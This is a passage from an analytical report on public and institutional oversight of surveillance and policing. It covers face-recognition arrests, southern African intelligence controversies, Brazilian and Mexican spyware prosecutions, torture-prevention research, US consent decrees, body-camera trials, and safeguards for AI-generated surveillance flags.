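Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he reached his conclusion. If so, the independent check failed because the person making it did not know that software had picked the suspect. The senior Israeli commanders were in a similar position when they read reports that left out whether an algorithm had proposed a target. A rule that every request must disclose the use of AI, along with the match score and the other candidates, would be almost no burden on an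 agency. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit how police use face matches in arrest warrants.

An officer can also satisfy the demand for corroboration too easily. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a similar claim by a woman named Woodruff against a Detroit officer. Police had found her photograph through face recognition and put it in a line-up with pictures of other women, and the victim of a carjacking picked her out. The judge found that her lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

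The victim's choice from the line-up was weaker evidence than it looked. The software searches for the face most like the one on the video, so an innocent person it proposes will tend to resemble the culprit, and a witness may pick her for that reason. Evidence that did not depend on her appearance, such as a phone record or a receipt from across town, would have tested the match. If courts accept such line-ups, an officer can hold one for protection from a lawsuit and still arrest the wrong person.

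## Case studies from states with weak oversight

A court ruling shows how a dispute ended, but seldom how it reached court or what happened to similar complaints that never did. Case studies can follow an episode from the first leak or draft law to the outcome, and they can include episodes that came to nothing. In *Democratising spy watching* (2026), Duncan and Munoriyarwa bring together such studies from eight southern African countries: Angola, Botswana, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. They wanted to know when public oversight changes what intelligence agencies do.

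### How the southern African study worked

In each of the eight countries, a local team chose events that had caused a public row over surveillance, such as a draft law, a compulsory registration scheme or news that the state had spied on a journalist. The methods included interviews with people involved, focus groups with activists, and analysis of laws, policies and press coverage. The comparison uses a most-similar design, as Duncan and Munoriyarwa explain in *Making the case for public oversight of intelligence-driven surveillance*. The countries share a history of colonial rule, political policing and struggles against both. These shared features cannot explain why campaigners won in one country and lost in another, so the explanation must lie in a difference between the countries.

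Duncan and Munoriyarwa report in *Current trajectories and future challenges for public oversight* that formal overseers, apart from judges, barely feature in the successful cases. Inspectors and parliamentary committees mostly lacked the power to act or depended on the people they were supposed to watch. The choice of cases probably exaggerates this result, because the researchers looked for public controversies, and an inspector who quietly makes a service delete a file does not cause one. The finding is good evidence that inspectors contributed little to the public controversies, but weaker evidence that they achieved nothing elsewhere.

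The editors also admit that they suspected from the start that organised responses would work better than individual ones, and that mass movements and splits among the powerful would help. They concluded much the same. Several of the researchers had been close to the events they describe, which probably got them interviews that a stranger would not have got, but may also incline them to credit the campaigners.

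### Botswana: a bill amended in 23 days

Botswana has a reputation as one of Africa's steadier democracies, but its main intelligence agency, the Directorate of Intelligence and Security (DIS), answers to the president. The president appoints the members of the parliamentary committee that oversees the DIS, and the committee reports to him. After the 2019 election, the opposition refused to join the committee because their leader thought the work was pointless.

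On 12 January 2022 the government published a bill on undercover operations and the interception of communications. The bill allowed the head of an investigating agency to approve either without a warrant if he had reason to think that waiting for one would defeat the purpose. The government hurried the bill through parliament, saying that it had to satisfy the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering.

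Balule's *Popular agency oversight of digital surveillance of communications and personal data* describes the campaign that followed. MPs on both sides cited his own research in the debate. Opponents of the bill first met MPs from both the governing party and the opposition, and stressed that their objections were not partisan. They then published warnings at home and abroad, and wrote to the president, the speaker and the minister. The Botswana Editors Forum hosted experts from five other countries in the region for about a week and a half, partly because the organisers thought no local group had the necessary expertise.

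The minister gave way, and the law the National Assembly passed on 4 February makes it a crime to intercept communications or run an undercover operation without a warrant. An agency that wants an undercover warrant must show the court that less intrusive methods would not work. A committee chaired by a serving or retired judge hears complaints.

This is some of the best evidence in the book that a campaign caused a change. Only 23 days passed between the bill's publication and the vote, the government reversed the clauses campaigners had attacked, and the minister told parliament he was responding to public unease and members' concerns. The government's haste may have helped the campaign, since a long fight would have delayed a law it needed quickly.

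The campaigners did not win a requirement that agencies tell people afterwards that they were watched. Without one, nobody outside the agencies can check whether they obey the new warrant requirement, and there are reasons to doubt that the DIS will. Two journalists told Balule that DIS insiders had warned them the agency was monitoring them. In July 2023 its officers raided the newspaper Mmegi and took journalists' phones and laptops. A year later the Court of Appeal found that the DIS had unlawfully tried to take over another agency's corruption investigation. Since the DIS ignored the limits of its remit in that case, it may ignore the warrant requirement too.

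### Angola: a reading group and a hunger strike

On 20 June 2015, police in Luanda, the Angolan capital, arrested 13 people at gunpoint. They had been meeting to discuss *From Dictatorship to Democracy*, Gene Sharp's book on peaceful resistance. Police detained two more men two days later, and prosecutors charged two women without detaining them, so Angolans call it the "15+2" case. Verde describes the case in *Intelligence-driven digital surveillance and public oversight success in an anocracy* (a regime that mixes democratic and authoritarian features), drawing on 21 interviews and his own experience. He is legal adviser to Maka Angola, a campaigning website that attacked the prosecution at the time.

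Most of the evidence came from covert recordings by two secret service agents, who joined the group's meetings and filmed them with a camera hidden in a pen. The government showed the footage in court and on television. Angola's constitution requires a judge's permission for surveillance, but no record of any warrant appeared, and the trial judge admitted the recordings anyway. The footage accurately showed young teachers, artists and students discussing non-violence, but this did not protect them, and military intelligence presented the meetings as a coup plot.

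One of the detainees, the rapper Luaty Beirão, went on hunger strike for 36 days. He had dual Portuguese and Angolan nationality, and his late father had run the president's foundation. The Portuguese press took up his story, and then so did the United Nations and the US State Department. The court still sentenced the 17 in March 2016 to prison terms ranging from two years and three months to eight years and six months. At the end of June the Supreme Court ordered their release, and on 20 July parliament passed an amnesty that ended the case.

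Verde's interviewees agreed that public pressure, at home and especially abroad, had forced the retreat. That is plausible, because the legal faults had been just as obvious in March as they were in June. But the government gave up little. The Supreme Court blamed the trial judge and ordered disciplinary proceedings against him, but he was promoted to the Court of Appeal in 2019. The amnesty also covered most of the economic crimes for which prosecutors might later have charged the country's leaders. Verde doubts that the case supports a general rule, because its circumstances were "almost unrepeatable".

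Angolans who are not on trial have little chance of finding out that somebody is watching them. In his foreword to the book by Duncan and Munoriyarwa, Rafael Marques de Morais, the journalist who founded Maka Angola, recalls a visit from a relative with a background in state security. On the way in, the relative ran into a colleague, who said he was there to watch "the journalist". Marques learned about the surveillance by chance, and most people have no such relative. The incident did not lead to better oversight. A later commentary, allAfrica's *Cybersecurity*, warns that a new Angolan cybersecurity bill would concentrate powers of surveillance and coercion in new state bodies.

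### Mozambique: a registry that nobody stopped

In 2008 and 2010, Mozambicans used text messages to publicise protests over food and fuel prices. In 2010 the government ordered everyone to register their SIM cards, and blocked numbers that stayed unregistered. It replaced the rules in 2015 and again in 2023, and now collects biometric data from subscribers. The telecoms regulator said it wanted to be able to identify and track every user. Mozambique has no general data protection law, and the government consulted neither the public nor parliament.

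In Mozambique, an anti-corruption group objected in 2010 and a press freedom group did so later, with hardly any effect. In *Surveillance as a mechanism of political control in Mozambique*, Nhanale and Nhamirre blame the political system first. Frelimo, the party that has governed since independence in 1975, dominates parliament and strongly influences the courts. The president leads both the party and the state, and the intelligence service, SISE, serves him directly. Its head never has to answer to parliament in public. The law treats defaming the head of state as a crime against state security, with a sentence of up to two years.

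Their second explanation is a lack of expertise. Mozambique has many capable organisations that monitor schools, health spending and mining, but hardly any that study intelligence, partly because of the law. Intelligence officers never retire but go into a reserve that keeps them legally bound to the service. A campaign group therefore cannot easily recruit someone who knows how the agency works.

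The same kind of scheme drew a very different response in the DRC, which set up a registry of mobile devices and taxed phone users to pay for it. Churches and other groups mobilised against the tax, and the government abolished it. People could see the tax on their phone credit, whereas they can't see the risk from a SIM registry, which may never affect them. In Mauritius, campaigners made a similarly abstract risk matter to voters. From 2013 they fought a plan to store citizens' fingerprints for a new identity card in a central database. The opposition took up the cause before an election, the government changed, and the state gave up the database. Chiumbu (2026), in *Factors influencing public oversight of digital surveillance for intelligence purposes*, calls this arguably the most impressive of the eight cases.

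The Mozambican study is the thinnest of the four because it relies on documents. Interviews might have shown whether potential campaigners were afraid, uninterested or busy with other things. Newer reports suggest fear, but they are not entirely independent. Modern Ghana's *Mozambique police accused of using spy networks to pursue government critics* describes criminal investigators who track government critics partly through telecoms surveillance, and quotes Nhamirre as an expert. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Crackdown on media freedom gains momentum in Mozambique* reports on a draft law that would limit each foreign news outlet to two correspondents. If such a law had applied to the Portuguese press in Angola, Beirão's hunger strike might have attracted much less attention.

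### South Africa: a broad campaign, then a court case

South Africa had by far the strongest institutions of the four, and its campaigners went furthest. In 2010 President Jacob Zuma's government introduced a bill that would have let the State Security Agency (SSA), the civilian intelligence service, classify large amounts of government information. The Right2Know coalition formed to oppose it, and by 2013 listed 136 supporting organisations, from residents' associations in informal settlements to religious groups. The coalition marched, lobbied, took legal advice and explained the bill in plain language. Parliament passed an improved version in 2013, but neither Zuma nor his successor, Cyril Ramaphosa, signed it, and in 2020 Ramaphosa sent it back to Parliament.

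Duncan's *The challenges of sustaining public oversight* traces the campaign through 20 interviews. Ramaphosa appointed her in 2018 to a panel that investigated abuses by the SSA, so she is not a neutral observer. The agency and the presidency did not agree to interviews.

In 2015 a court case involving Zuma accidentally brought out a transcript proving that the state had been listening to Sam Sole since 2008. Sole is managing editor of amaBhungane, a non-profit centre for investigative journalism. The proof allowed amaBhungane to challenge Rica, the main interception law, and win. A labour court dispute had also confirmed that police had put two Sunday Times reporters under surveillance, and other journalists had heard through tip-offs that they were being watched. Journalists were hard to organise as a group, but amaBhungane could go to court on its own because it raised money for the case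 and its lawyers charged reduced fees.

In 2021, 13 years after the tapping began, the Constitutional Court found serious defects in the law:

- Nobody ever told people that the state had intercepted their communications, even when the investigation was over.
- The judge who approved interceptions lacked independence and heard only the agency's side.
- Agencies did not have to tell the judge that a target was a journalist or a lawyer.
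- The law said too little about how agencies should handle what they collected.
- No law at all authorised the SSA's bulk interception of communications.

Most of these defects are ones the European Court of Human Rights tests for when it reviews secret surveillance. The ruling on bulk interception matters most for AI, because bulk interception collects the huge amounts of text and speech that language models can sort. But the court objected that no law allowed the practice, so parliament could meet the objection by passing one.

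Duncan argues that the judgment strengthened the judge's role and forced the state to change a law it had long neglected. By then, however, the popular campaign had faded. Right2Know let almost anyone take part, so its agenda grew until activists struggled to connect the issues on it. With unemployment very high, paid staff and unpaid volunteers quarrelled, and some people came to meetings for the travel allowance. The professional organisations gradually left. A plan to reorganise around small teams with defined members came too late.

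The SSA contributed to the damage. Documents declassified around 2019 confirmed that it had paid people to pose as activists inside organisations such as Right2Know. This should have been the campaign's strongest evidence, but members began to speculate privately about which of their colleagues had been the spies. Zuma's departure had also removed the person many of them had united against.

The state made fewer concessions under weaker outside pressure. According to Duncan and Munoriyarwa, parliament and the government tried to interpret the judgment as conservatively as possible. Reforms widened the intelligence services' mandate from national security threats to national security "interests", a much vaguer term. Ramaphosa also moved the SSA into the presidency and abolished the post of intelligence minister, removing a layer of supervision.

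### Why South Africa's watchdogs could not do the job

On paper, South Africa already had the official overseers that campaigners elsewhere were asking for. The inspector-general of intelligence can investigate complaints from the public, and Right2Know helped activists submit them with evidence and legal assistance, but the office largely failed to make findings. When amaBhungane asked about Sole, the inspector-general would neither confirm nor deny that he had been under surveillance, which the court transcript later proved.

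Some of the weakness in oversight came from how the inspector-general's office was set up. Its recommendations do not bind the agencies, which ignore most of them. The State Security Agency administers the office's budget, staff and computer systems, so an inspector who antagonizes the agency still depends on it for salaries and email. The choice of inspector was also political. In 2016 the governing party proposed Cecil Burgess, who had chaired parliament's intelligence committee in near-total secrecy, and withdrew his nomination only after a public campaign.

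The auditor-general, who checks the accounts of every government department, could not properly check the large share of the SSA's money that went on covert operations, because those operations were secret. The auditors could qualify their opinion on the accounts, which warned parliament that some spending was unverified, but they could not say where the money had gone. Duncan and Munoriyarwa describe how politically connected people looted the agency's budget.

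Campaigners outside South Africa reportedly seldom asked about intelligence budgets, although an agency's budget limits what it can do. Campaigns over spending may be easier to win than campaigns over operations. In Mozambique, courts convicted senior officials of the intelligence service, SISE, over secret state-backed loans worth more than a billion dollars, but nobody there has held the service accountable for its surveillance.

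### Prosecutions in Brazil and Mexico

Courts can also punish officials for illegal surveillance, and Brazil has gone unusually far. In March 2023 the newspaper O Globo revealed that ABIN, the national intelligence agency, had used a program called FirstMile to locate people through their mobile phones without a court order while Jair Bolsonaro was president. Federal police arrested two ABIN employees that October, and later named politicians, journalists and Supreme Court judges among the targets.

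In June 2025 the police finished their inquiry into the tracking by ABIN, Brazil's intelligence agency, and accused more than 30 people, including Alexandre Ramagem, who had run the agency under Bolsonaro. That September the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and Ramagem of plotting a coup and sentenced Ramagem to 16 years. The coup case was separate from the police inquiry, although prosecutors had presented the misuse of ABIN as part of the plot. Ramagem left for the United States.

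Brazil's police could investigate because Bolsonaro had lost the 2022 election, so the people under suspicion no longer controlled the government. The surveillance targets were also powerful, which helped the case. But police listed Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who supervised the inquiry, as one of those targets, which weakens the result in one respect.

Mexico had evidence earlier but has achieved much less. In 2017 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab and Mexican campaigners showed that somebody had used Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone, against journalists, lawyers and investigators looking into the disappearance of 43 students. Federal prosecutors opened an inquiry, although their own office had been a Pegasus customer. They made their first arrest in 2021, of a technician for a private company. A judge acquitted him in January 2024 but accepted that someone had spied on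 the journalist Carmen Aristegui.

Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who became president of Mexico in 2018, had promised that his government would not spy on its critics. Campaigners later found traces of Pegasus spyware on the phones of journalists and a human rights defender who had been investigating abuses by the army. López Obrador denied any spying and said the army did intelligence work. In July 2025 the attorney general's office began investigating Israeli press reports that businessmen had paid former president Enrique Peña Nieto in connection with Pegasus contracts. Peña Nieto denied the allegation. By the end of that year, no senior official had been convicted of using the spyware illegally.

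### The conditions for success, tested against the failures

Duncan and Munoriyarwa conclude that public oversight was more likely to succeed when the courts were willing to rule against the government on national security, the intelligence agency obeyed the courts, the campaign had an international element, and established organisations combined technical knowledge of surveillance with popular campaigning. The table roughly applies these four conditions to six episodes.

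| Episode | Willing court | Obedient agency | International attention | Skill and popular base | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, interception law | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, at first | Court struck down parts of the law |
| Botswana, 2022 bill | Not needed | Doubtful | Yes | Some of each | Minister amended the bill |
| Angola, reading group | Only after the outcry | Not tested | Yes | Neither | Defendants freed |
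| Namibia, SIM registration | Yes, in another case | Yes, in another case | Yes | Skill, small base | Registration went ahead |
| Mozambique, SIM registration | No | Not tested | Little | Neither | Registration went ahead |
| Mexico, Pegasus | Partly | No | Yes | Skill, small base | No senior official convicted |

Namibia is the hardest case to reconcile with the list. Its campaigners understood the technology and explained it well. When the intelligence service tried to stop the newspaper *The Patriot* from publishing a report on corruption, a court refused and the service accepted the ruling. Yet the government still introduced SIM registration, although it took many years. Campaigners in Angola, by contrast, won with foreign attention as their only advantage.

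The size of the demand explains these results better than the four conditions do. Releasing 17 well-known prisoners caused the Angolan government some embarrassment but didn't reduce its surveillance powers. A SIM registry is useful to the police every day, so a government will put up with much more criticism to keep it. The DRC fits this explanation, since public pressure ended the tax on phone users and helped free Stanislas Bujakera, a journalist convicted partly on dubious evidence about his internet address, but neither concession stopped the intelligence service from watching people. Mauritius fits less well, because the government there gave up a valuable database, though only after a change of government.

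Mexico's case suggests adding another condition to the list, that investigators not work for the suspects. The evidence there convinced newspapers around the world, but prosecutors had to investigate agencies that included their own. Brazil's police had less of a conflict of interest because the government had changed. Colombian lawyers had to go to the Inter-American Court because their state protected the people spying on them.

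International attention is the condition that matters most for low-accountability states, since it does not depend on their own institutions. Duncan and Munoriyarwa propose that weak authoritarian governments give way to foreign pressure, while strong ones may become more determined to resist it. This theory is hard to test, because it can never be wrong if analysts judge a government's strength by whether it gave way. They need an independent measure, such as election results. In Angola the governing party's share of the vote fell from 81% in 2008 to 71% in 2012 and 61% in 2017, so the party was weakening when the government freed the reading group.

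### How much eight countries can prove

Duncan and Munoriyarwa chose their own criteria for success, which include freeing or sparing people whom a court had wrongly convicted, making a government at least partly drop a project, and getting a law rewritten. These results are worthwhile and outsiders can verify them, but none measures whether an agency watched fewer people afterwards or had better reasons for watching them. They acknowledge that even the successful campaigns were episodic, and credit only Botswana and South Africa with lasting changes to the law.

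Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, but the study covers only eight countries, so most combinations never occur in it. The countries also differ in wealth, population and recent wars, any of which might explain an outcome. The most-similar design therefore helps rule out some explanations but cannot show which of the rest is correct. Following events closely within one country, as Balule does in Botswana, gives better evidence of cause than comparing outcomes across all eight.

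Hardly any of the cases directly involve AI. Angola's spies used a hidden camera, Sole's calls were tapped in the ordinary way, and FirstMile gave ABIN a phone's location without scoring anybody. But several of the campaigns were about data that surveillance AI depends on. A SIM registry attaches a name to every phone number, and Myanmar's military has combined SIM records with identity and bank records in the system behind its checkpoints. Campaigners may find it easier to stop the collection of such data than to challenge software that already uses it, because governments have to announce a registration scheme but not a scoring program.

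The study is least encouraging about the states that most need outside pressure. It found no real breakthrough against surveillance abuses in Mozambique or Zimbabwe. In Zimbabwe the public hardly reacted even when prominent people turned out to be under surveillance, possibly because many were politicians few people trusted. The study does not cover countries such as China and Myanmar, where campaigners face far greater danger.

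South Africa could produce the evidence that the other cases lack. Its agencies must now notify people after intercepting their communications. If the state published the number of notices, and how many went to journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians, outsiders could see whether the ruling had changed whom the agencies watch. Balule wants Botswana to introduce notification for the same reason, and writes that it would be a cause for concern if most of the people notified were journalists.

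## Statistics and field experiments on overseeing police and detention

Counting South Africa's notices would show whether agencies behave differently once outsiders have some power over them. Studies of surveillance AI rarely measure this, but researchers have measured it for police forces and places of detention. They compared torture, killings and uses of force with and without outside supervision, and in some cases assigned the supervision at random. Although none of this work concerned AI, it covered armed officials who work out of sight and keep their own records, as do secret-service officers who review flags.

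### Which safeguards went with less torture

The most ambitious of these studies is Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016). For each year from 1985 to 2014, researchers worked out how much torture took place in 16 countries, including Britain, Turkey, Ethiopia and Indonesia, and which safeguards existed. Petersen guesses in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* (2018) that this took at least 30 years of working time, so nobody is likely to repeat it soon.

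Carver and Handley sorted the safeguards into four groups. Detention safeguards cover the first hours and days in custody, such as telling the family, allowing a lawyer and bringing the prisoner promptly before a judge. The other three groups cover the prosecution of torturers, complaints procedures, and monitors who visit places of detention. In every group they scored the law separately from what officials did, giving each item up to two points for meeting international standards.

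They also built their own torture score, because existing scales tended to penalise openness. One scale made torture look much more common in Britain than in Ethiopia because it relied on known cases, and fewer cases become known in a closed state. The new score runs from zero to five. A country gets up to three points for how often torture happens, one more if it happens throughout the country, and one more if the methods are especially severe.

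| What officials did in practice | Link with less torture | After allowing for democracy, conflict, wealth and population |
|---|---|---|
| Detention safeguards | Strongest by far | Held up in nearly every model |
| Prosecuting torturers | Second strongest | Not consistent |
| Independent monitoring | Third strongest | Not consistent |
| Handling complaints | Weak | Not consistent |

In all four groups, the laws themselves were only weakly linked with torture. The item most strongly linked with less torture was a detention practice, the absence of unofficial places of detention. Torture was also less common where families were told where the prisoner was, prisoners had access to a lawyer, interrogations were recorded, and there was less reliance on confessions.

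Unlike an inspectorate or an ombudsman, detention safeguards bring in somebody with a reason to object while the interrogation is still going on. A mother who knows which police station holds her son can go there that evening, whereas a complaints office usually hears about the case weeks later, if at all. Carver wrote on the blog International Law Observer that complaints bodies had no detectable preventive effect, although they may give individuals some remedy. This supports the earlier doubts about "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on victims to complain. In Hungary, the authorities can charge people with slander if they accuse a named officer of ill-treatment and a medical examination does not support the accusation.

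The evidence on monitoring is more mixed than supporters of monitoring suggest. APT, a Geneva organisation that promotes visits to places of detention, reads Carver and Handley's study as showing that monitors clearly reduce torture. The simple comparison supports this, but the link became unreliable once Carver and Handley allowed for democracy and the other background factors. Monitors may work partly by getting detention safeguards adopted, and that part of their effect would appear in a model that includes both as an effect of the safeguards. The study also provides little evidence about national preventive mechanisms, the visiting bodies that states must set up under a UN protocol, because only two of the countries had a working one during the period studied.

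Monitors' reports can also help prisoners in court. A German prisoner complained to the European Court of Human Rights about random strip searches. His lawyers submitted a report by Germany's own monitoring body that criticised the searches, and he won.

### How far to trust the ranking

Petersen, a former vice-chair of the UN subcommittee that inspects places of detention, admires the book but thinks it ranks safeguards that only work together. A medical examination does little if a police officer stands within earshot, or if no judge acts on the doctor's report. In Spain, terrorism suspects in police custody could have a lawyer, but they were not allowed to talk to the lawyer and sometimes never saw them. Officials can cite such ineffective safeguards as proof that nobody is mistreating prisoners.

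A government that has decided to stop torture will probably close its secret prisons and start notifying families at about the same time, so these safeguards may reflect that decision and contribute less than the figures suggest. Controlling for democracy does not solve this problem, because measures of democracy cover how a country chooses its rulers, not what those rulers want from the police. India was a parliamentary democracy throughout the period, and torture there stayed common. Sixteen countries over 30 years also give up to 480 yearly observations, but most countries change slowly, so there is much less independent evidence than that number implies.

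The torture score can also rate very different patterns of torture the same. A country with a few cases of severe torture spread across its territory scores three, one point each for frequency, spread and severity. A country where police in half the territory routinely use less severe torture also scores three. A police force that switches from beatings to sleep deprivation can therefore lower its country's score without torturing fewer people. The book presents Turkey's improvement as a success, but Petersen fears that such a switch explains part of it, because methods that leave no marks are harder to document and officials can label them as something milder.

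Petersen's example from Georgia makes a better case for monitoring. Monitors there visited police stations in some areas every week, and torture by the police fell dramatically. Pooling Georgia with countries where monitors came rarely or did the work badly would hide such a result. But Georgia was also passing an anti-torture law and educating officials and the public, so the fall cannot be attributed to the visits alone.

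Carver and Handley (2020), in *Evaluating national preventive mechanisms*, have since proposed a method for judging the visiting bodies themselves. It separates how well a body performs from whether it has any impact. An inspectorate that publishes excellent reports to a minister who ignores them would do well on performance but badly on impact.

### Federal supervision of American police

American evidence comes closer to measuring how one overseer affects one agency. Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to investigate local police forces that it suspects of routine misconduct. An investigation usually takes about a year. It may lead to a consent decree, which is a legally binding reform agreement, often with a team of court-appointed monitors, or only to a letter of advice. By 2017 the department had investigated 69 agencies and settled with 40, but courts could enforce only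 half of those settlements.

*Going Local* (Goh, 2020) examined deaths caused by police in more than 900 departments between 2000 and 2016. Federal officials had intervened in 36 of those departments. The table gives the estimates from Goh's summary for the London School of Economics.

| Federal action | Change in deaths caused by police |
|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | 27% fewer |
| Consent decree with court-appointed monitors | 29% fewer |
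| Consent decree without monitors | No significant change |
| Letter of advice | 85% more |

If these estimates are right, an agreement needs someone to return and check on it, and advice without a threat may be worse than no advice. Goh suggests that departments saw the letters as a mild rebuke and felt free to carry on. In the reviewer model's terms, officers who had expected trouble learned that harming an innocent person would bring them very little punishment.

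The comparison has weaknesses. It divides only 36 police departments among four kinds of intervention, and a rise of 85% could mean a city going from two deaths a year to nearly four. The Justice Department also chose where to intervene, usually after a notorious incident, and a force at its worst often improves without help. That could explain some of the falls, but not the rise after letters. George W. Bush's administration preferred letters and started no new settlements between 2000 and 2008, so something else about those years may have affected the result.

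Goh's count of deaths is a strength because it comes from Fatal Encounters, an independent database that draws on public records, press reports and volunteers. Official American sources missed about half of these deaths. A researcher who relied on those sources could have mistaken a department that reported fewer deaths for one that caused fewer.

Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer, in *Policing the Police* (2020), measured how the same kind of investigation affected crime. On average, homicides and total crime fell after investigations that did not follow a viral killing. In five cities where the investigation did follow one, crime rose sharply. Devi and Fryer estimate almost 900 extra homicides and 34,000 extra serious crimes there over two years. Their preferred explanation is that officers withdrew from the streets. In Chicago, encounters between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the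 month after the department announced its investigation.

It is hard to blame the investigation alone. Premkumar (2020) points out in *Intensified Scrutiny and Bureaucratic Effort* that a notorious killing can itself change how hard police work, how willing residents are to help them or report crimes, and how offenders behave. These changes may begin before any investigator arrives.

Withdrawal also complicates Goh's finding. If officers stop far fewer people, they will kill fewer people even if they treat each person they stop as before. A mayor might accept or reject that trade, but needs to know whether killings fell because officers made fewer stops or because they treated people differently during stops. Goh's summary does not separate these two explanations.

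American federal supervision has also been easy to end. In March 2025, The Marshall Project counted eight agencies where investigators had found civil rights violations but no consent decree was in place, and judges had not yet ruled on decrees signed in Louisville and Minneapolis. In May the Trump administration dropped both agreements and several investigations, including those in Phoenix and Memphis, according to NU Political Review's *When Oversight Ends* (2025). A senior Justice Department official argued that the decrees took control of policing away from local communities. Minneapolis kept some protection because it had a separate court-enforced settlement with the state of Minnesota, which the federal government could not cancel.

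### Two camera trials in Brazil

In a trial lasting about three months in late 2018 in Santa Catarina, a state in southern Brazil, researchers randomly chose 150 police officers to wear body cameras and 295 to go without. They also picked two days each week on which nobody wore one. *Monitoring Technology* (Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) compares police call-outs with and without a camera present, from a total of 17,665.

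Officers reported using force in 0.69% of call-outs without a camera and 0.26% of those with one, a fall of 61%. Force was rare, so this difference probably depends on fewer than a hundred incidents. Arrests and the use of handcuffs did not fall significantly. The officers reported their own use of force, which would normally be a serious flaw, but Barbosa and colleagues argue that cameras should make officers more truthful, in which case the real fall was larger. Other records support this argument, since officers with cameras filed fewer incomplete reports and recorded 69% more domestic violence. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do Body-worn Cameras Change Police Behavior in Brazil?* describes a similar increase in police records, especially of domestic violence, in a São Paulo pilot.

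Officers recorded only 24% of the call-outs at which a camera was present. Many call-outs required no recording because they involved no contact with a citizen, but the footage alone can hardly explain the effect. The possibility of a recording seems to have mattered, and it mattered most when a junior officer wore the camera. When only senior officers had one, they recorded less often and the improvements largely disappeared. Junior officers may have cared more about their careers, and their seniors may have behaved better in front of a subordinate who could record them.

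Earlier trials, mostly in the United States and Britain, found little or no effect from body-worn cameras. Barbosa and colleagues argue that many of these trials compared whole shifts or groups of officers, so officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them. When they analysed their own data in those coarser ways, the estimated effect shrank.

The trial of police cameras in Rio de Janeiro was in Rocinha, a poor, densely built settlement of about 120,000 people where drug traffickers and police fought over territory. In a survey a month before it began, 61% of residents said they feared being killed by the police. Magaloni, Melo and Robles (2023), in *Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers*, assigned cameras at random to police shifts from December 2015 to November 2016. Units with cameras registered 39% fewer stop-and-searches and similar encounters, 43% fewer responses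 to calls from the operations centre, and 60% fewer responses to people asking for help in the street.

Officers left the camera off in about half of the incidents they registered. Those who said they had injured somebody in the past year recorded less than their colleagues, so supervisors had the least footage of the officers they most needed to watch. The researchers wanted to make evasion harder by telling some units to keep their cameras on throughout the shift, but dropped the rule because officers objected so strongly.

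In 2013 Amarildo de Souza, a bricklayer, disappeared after entering a police building in Rocinha. Cameras in the building filmed him going in, but the commander claimed that he had left through a door whose camera was broken. Investigators later implicated the commander and several of his officers in De Souza's torture and death.

### Who starts the record

Both trials relied on police data, but they differed in who first recorded an incident. In Santa Catarina, 92% of the events started with an emergency call, which the central dispatch service logged before any officer arrived. The operators did not know who was wearing a camera. Officers could still write poor reports, but they could not remove the record of the call. In Rocinha, the leader of the unit registered each incident, and Magaloni and colleagues think that many encounters were never registered. Some of the apparent withdrawal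 from policing may therefore be due to officers recording fewer of their encounters.

An AI system's log can have the same weakness when the agency controls it. The unit that uses the software may decide when logging is on, which searches count as tests, and whether a name copied onto another list needs an entry. Missing entries would matter less if they were random. Suppose careful officers handle 800 flags, wrongly approve 5% of them and log four decisions in five. Careless officers handle 200, wrongly approve 60% and log one decision in five. An inspector reading the log would find mistakes in about 8% of entries, although 16% of all decisions were mistakes.

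Santa Catarina suggests the remedy of a second count made outside the unit. A phone company can count the lines it connected for an intelligence service, and a prison can count the people who arrived. If the service's log shows 300 approved wiretaps but the phone companies connected 450, an inspector can start by investigating the difference, without understanding the software.

The Rocinha experiment also suggests that monitoring supervisors helps. When the researchers gave supervisors cameras, the chance that a shift registered any incident rose from about 1% to 4%, whether or not the officers below them wore cameras. The unit had only two supervisors, so the estimate is fragile, and the researchers' explanation, that supervisors on camera managed their officers more closely, is a guess. The equivalent for an AI system would be to log managers' actions as carefully as reviewers', including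 who lowered the threshold or restored a name that an officer had cleared.

### Why friendlier policing changed little

Community policing, unlike cameras and monitors, is meant to improve officers' relations with the public rather than constrain them. It includes regular foot patrols, neighbourhood meetings and ways for residents to report problems. Graeme Blair, Jeremy Weinstein and colleagues tested it with police forces in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda, using random assignment in every country and comparable measures. In *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime in the Global South* (2021), they reported that the programmes mostly failed to improve relations between police and citizens and did not reduce crime.

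The forces had implemented the programmes unevenly. Senior commanders often did not prioritise them, supportive officers moved to other posts, and police lacked the resources to follow up on what residents told them. These explanations come from comparing the six sites afterwards, so they are less certain than the overall result, but they are still plausible. For example, a resident who reports a problem at a meeting and sees nothing happen has little reason to attend the next one.

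A different programme did better in Rio. From 2008 the state stationed permanent police units in favelas to work closely with residents. An earlier evaluation, cited by Magaloni and colleagues, found that these units cut killings by police by more than 40%, although killings rose in some areas. That evaluation lacked random assignment. The programme was also much larger, with over 10,000 officers at its height, and it changed where the police were and what commanders asked of them.

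An intelligence service could easily copy the weaker version by holding public consultations on AI ethics or opening an enquiries desk. The six trials give no reason to expect this to change how officers treat a flag unless somebody in the service has the authority and staff to act on what the public says.

### From the police station to the flag

An AI flag that leads to an arrest needs hardly any new safeguard, because family, lawyers and judges can then do what they do for any other prisoner. Detainees in Xinjiang had no lawyer and no hearing, and restoring both would have protected them without anyone inspecting the software.

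Cases are harder when the agency watches somebody without arresting them. The table matches custody safeguards with their nearest equivalents for an AI flag. Nobody has measured whether these equivalents reduce harm.

| In custody | For a flag | How an agency could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No unofficial places of detention | An outside body holds a register of every watchlist and target list | Officers keep a private copy |
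| Notice to family and a lawyer | Notice to an independent lawyer at the time, and to the person later | The lawyer gets a summary without the evidence |
| Recorded interrogation | A saved copy of what the reviewer saw, with the reason for approval | Reviewers paste in stock reasons |
| Less reliance on confessions | No action on a score alone | A second source repeats the first |
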